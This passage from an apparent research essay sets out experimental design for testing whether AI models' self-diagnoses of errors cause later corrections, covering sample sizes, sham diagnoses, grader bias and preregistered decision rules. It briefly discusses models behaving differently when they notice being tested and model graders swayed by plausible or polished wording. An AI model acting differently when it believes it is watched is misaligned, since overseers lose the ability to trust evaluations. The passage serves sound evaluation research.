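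It is less clear how much this matters in models without such training. Jonnalagadda (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had little effect on reasoning models' behavior. In Kaplan's study, there was as much change on the questions that looked most like tests as on the others. Still, it would be sensible to place the later task among ordinary-looking work and have raters judge whether some conditions look more like tests than others.

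### How many items are enough?

In the invented example with 200 failures, the model fixed 25% of them on a plain retry and 31% with its own diagnosis. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, called 80% power, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of items, n. With those two choices it becomes:

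n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / difference²

If each condition uses different items, the variance is the sum of p(1 − p) for the two success rates, or (0.25 × 0.75) + (0.31 × 0.69) = 0.401. Detecting the difference of 0.06 then requires about 875 items per condition.

Using the same items in both conditions requires far fewer items, because an item's difficulty affects both results. Suppose 10% of items succeed only with the diagnosis and 4% succeed only without it. The difference is still 6 points, but the variance is now 0.14 − 0.06² = 0.136, so about 300 items are enough.

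The more informative comparisons need more. The table uses the numbers from the invented example.

| Difference to detect | Different items, per condition | Same items in both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retry 25%, own diagnosis 31% | 875 | 300 |
| Sham diagnosis 27%, own diagnosis 31% | 2,000 | 580 |
| Accurate diagnoses add 7.5 points, inaccurate ones add 5 | – | 7,000 |

The second row assumes that 8% of items succeed only with the model's own diagnosis and 4% only with the sham. The third row assumes that 40% of diagnoses are accurate and that 14% of items change outcome in each group. A study large enough to show that diagnoses help could easily be far too small to show that accurate diagnoses help more than inaccurate ones.

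Running each item several times averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but not the differences between items. In one of Miller's examples, the smallest difference that an experiment with 198 questions can detect falls from 13.2 points with one answer per question to 7.5 points with ten. With unlimited answers, it would still be about 6.6 points (calculated). Miller advises against reducing noise by making the model's choices less random, because this changes the behavior under study and can make the results less precise.

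Items from the same session are not independent, because they follow the same diagnosis and each can affect the next. If a session contains m items whose results have a correlation of ρ, a common approximation is:

equivalent number of independent items = total items / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If an experiment has 30 sessions of ten items each, and results within a session have a correlation of 0.2, the 300 items provide about as much information as 107 independent ones. Miller found that ignoring this kind of grouping made one reading test look three times as precise as it was. An experimenter can avoid most of the problem by starting every item from a fresh copy of the saved session.

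Copying doesn't help if all the items depend on one stored note or one training run. Testing a retrained model on 1,000 tasks shows what that run produced, but another run on the same data might turn out differently. The experimenter would need several notes or runs to draw a general conclusion.

### Why swapping the diagnosis is better than mediation analysis

Researchers could instead let models write diagnoses freely, rate the accuracy of each one, and run a mediation analysis like those used to study insight in psychotherapy. The treatment would be the request to reflect, the mediator would be the accuracy of the diagnosis, and the outcome would be whether the model corrects its error. As in psychotherapy, this works only if no unmeasured factor affects both the mediator and the outcome, and the difficulty of the problem almost certainly affects both. Errors in the accuracy ratings would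 also distort the result.

Research on the question-behavior effect shows how hard it is to establish a mediator. *Why does asking questions change health behaviours?* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2013) tested whether questions work by making people's attitudes come to mind more easily. In a trial with 151 university staff and students, attitudes toward healthy food did come to mind more easily for people who had been asked about their intentions to eat healthily. But the 2015 review, by many of the same researchers, found little support for this explanation or the main alternatives. The explanation could still be right, because too few of the reviewed studies had measured how quickly attitudes came to mind for the review to test it directly.

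A weak correlation can also hide a causal effect. Heidari and colleagues found almost no relationship between how test-like a prompt looked in a model's activations and whether the model mentioned being tested. But pushing the activations in the "test" direction made the model mention being tested more often.

Swapping the diagnosis gives stronger evidence because the experimenter chooses which diagnosis the model gets, so the choice doesn't depend on the problem's difficulty. A second sham diagnosis with a wrong cause for the same failure, such as "I misspelled the new name," can show whether the stated cause made the difference.

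### Graders that reward the wording

A program can check a renamed function by running the tests, but other tasks need a person or a model to grade them. Even the measure of avoidance in *BenchTrace* was right only 81.8% of the time. Grading errors do the most damage when they favor one condition, as they would if a grader gave a model credit for sounding sorry.

Graders respond to wording. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), plausible explanations shifted model graders' verdicts about as much as deliberate persuasion did, even though the answers stayed the same. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites earlier work in which graders preferred eloquent answers to more accurate ones. *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a study of six models whose revisions often improved the wording but not the quality of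 the answer. The models also favored their own output, and this bias grew with each round. A polished apology could plausibly sway graders too, though these studies didn't test apologies.

Using several graders won't necessarily help, because they may share a bias. Contreras found that when three AI judges rated how wordy models were, their ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings.

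Researchers can correct a score if they know how often the grader is wrong. The formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) is:

corrected rate = (graded rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A grader's sensitivity is the share of real successes it accepts, and its specificity is the share of real failures it rejects. Suppose a model succeeds 30% of the time with or without a diagnosis. The grader accepts 90% of successes, but it also accepts 10% of failures when the model doesn't apologize and 20% when it does.

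| | True rate | Graded rate | Corrected with the same error rates | Corrected with each condition's own error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No apology | 30% | 34% | 30% | 30% |
| Apology | 30% | 41% | 38.75% | 30% |

The grader creates a false gain of 7 points, which is larger than the real effect in the earlier example. Correcting the scores in both conditions with the error rates from the plain answers makes this false gain even larger, so people need to check a sample of grades from every condition. Correction also still requires a good grader, because *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that corrected scores can become much less reliable as the grader gets worse.

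It is better to show the grader only the finished work, without the apology. If that isn't possible, the experimenter can add the same apology to answers known to be wrong and check whether their grades rise. Grading each answer twice is not enough. Kaplan's grader gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it graded a reply again, but a grader can be consistently wrong.

### Rules fixed in advance

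Six conditions can be paired in 15 ways, so the six tests give 90 comparisons. Even if diagnoses had no effect, we would expect about four or five of these to be significant at the 5% level. The researchers should therefore choose the main comparison before they see any results and correct the others for multiple comparisons, which software such as *evalci* (2026) can do. They should also register this plan, because in the trials that Miles and colleagues reviewed, the effect of asking appeared only in the unregistered ones, though those trials may have differed in other ways.

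The main comparison could be the model's own diagnosis against a sham, on new tasks with the same fault. Suppose the researchers decide that a difference of less than 3 points is too small to matter. They could then use these rules:

| Conclusion | Do accurate diagnoses go with more corrections? | Own diagnosis compared with sham |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | Yes | 90% confidence interval entirely between −3 and +3 points |
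| Causation | Yes or no | 95% confidence interval entirely above zero, and better than a plain retry |
| Neither | No clear relationship, in a study large enough to detect a useful one | 90% confidence interval entirely between −3 and +3 points |
| Undecided | Any other result | Any other result |

If a result meets the rules for both causation and a negligible effect, the researchers should report a real effect that is too small to matter. A diagnosis could beat a sham just because the sham did harm, so the second rule includes the plain retry.

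Showing that an effect is negligible can take more data than detecting one. If 12% of items change outcome between conditions, half in each direction, a study needs about 1,140 items, each tested in both conditions, for an 80% chance of showing that the effect is negligible under the 3-point rule (calculated). A smaller study that finds no significant difference will often have to report "undecided."

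To count as predictive, a diagnosis should also have to predict the later errors of the model that wrote it better than it predicts those of other models. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' descriptions of themselves fit other models about as well. If a diagnosis predicts another model's later errors equally well, it probably reflects which problems are hard.

Causation in this sense means only that the diagnosis changed behavior. To call the change a correction, the researchers also need to set a limit on overcorrection, such as a loss of no more than 3 points on items where the previously mistaken response is correct. Each conclusion applies only to the test that produced it. If the session without notes shows a clear difference between conditions, the researchers should find out why before drawing any conclusion about lasting change.
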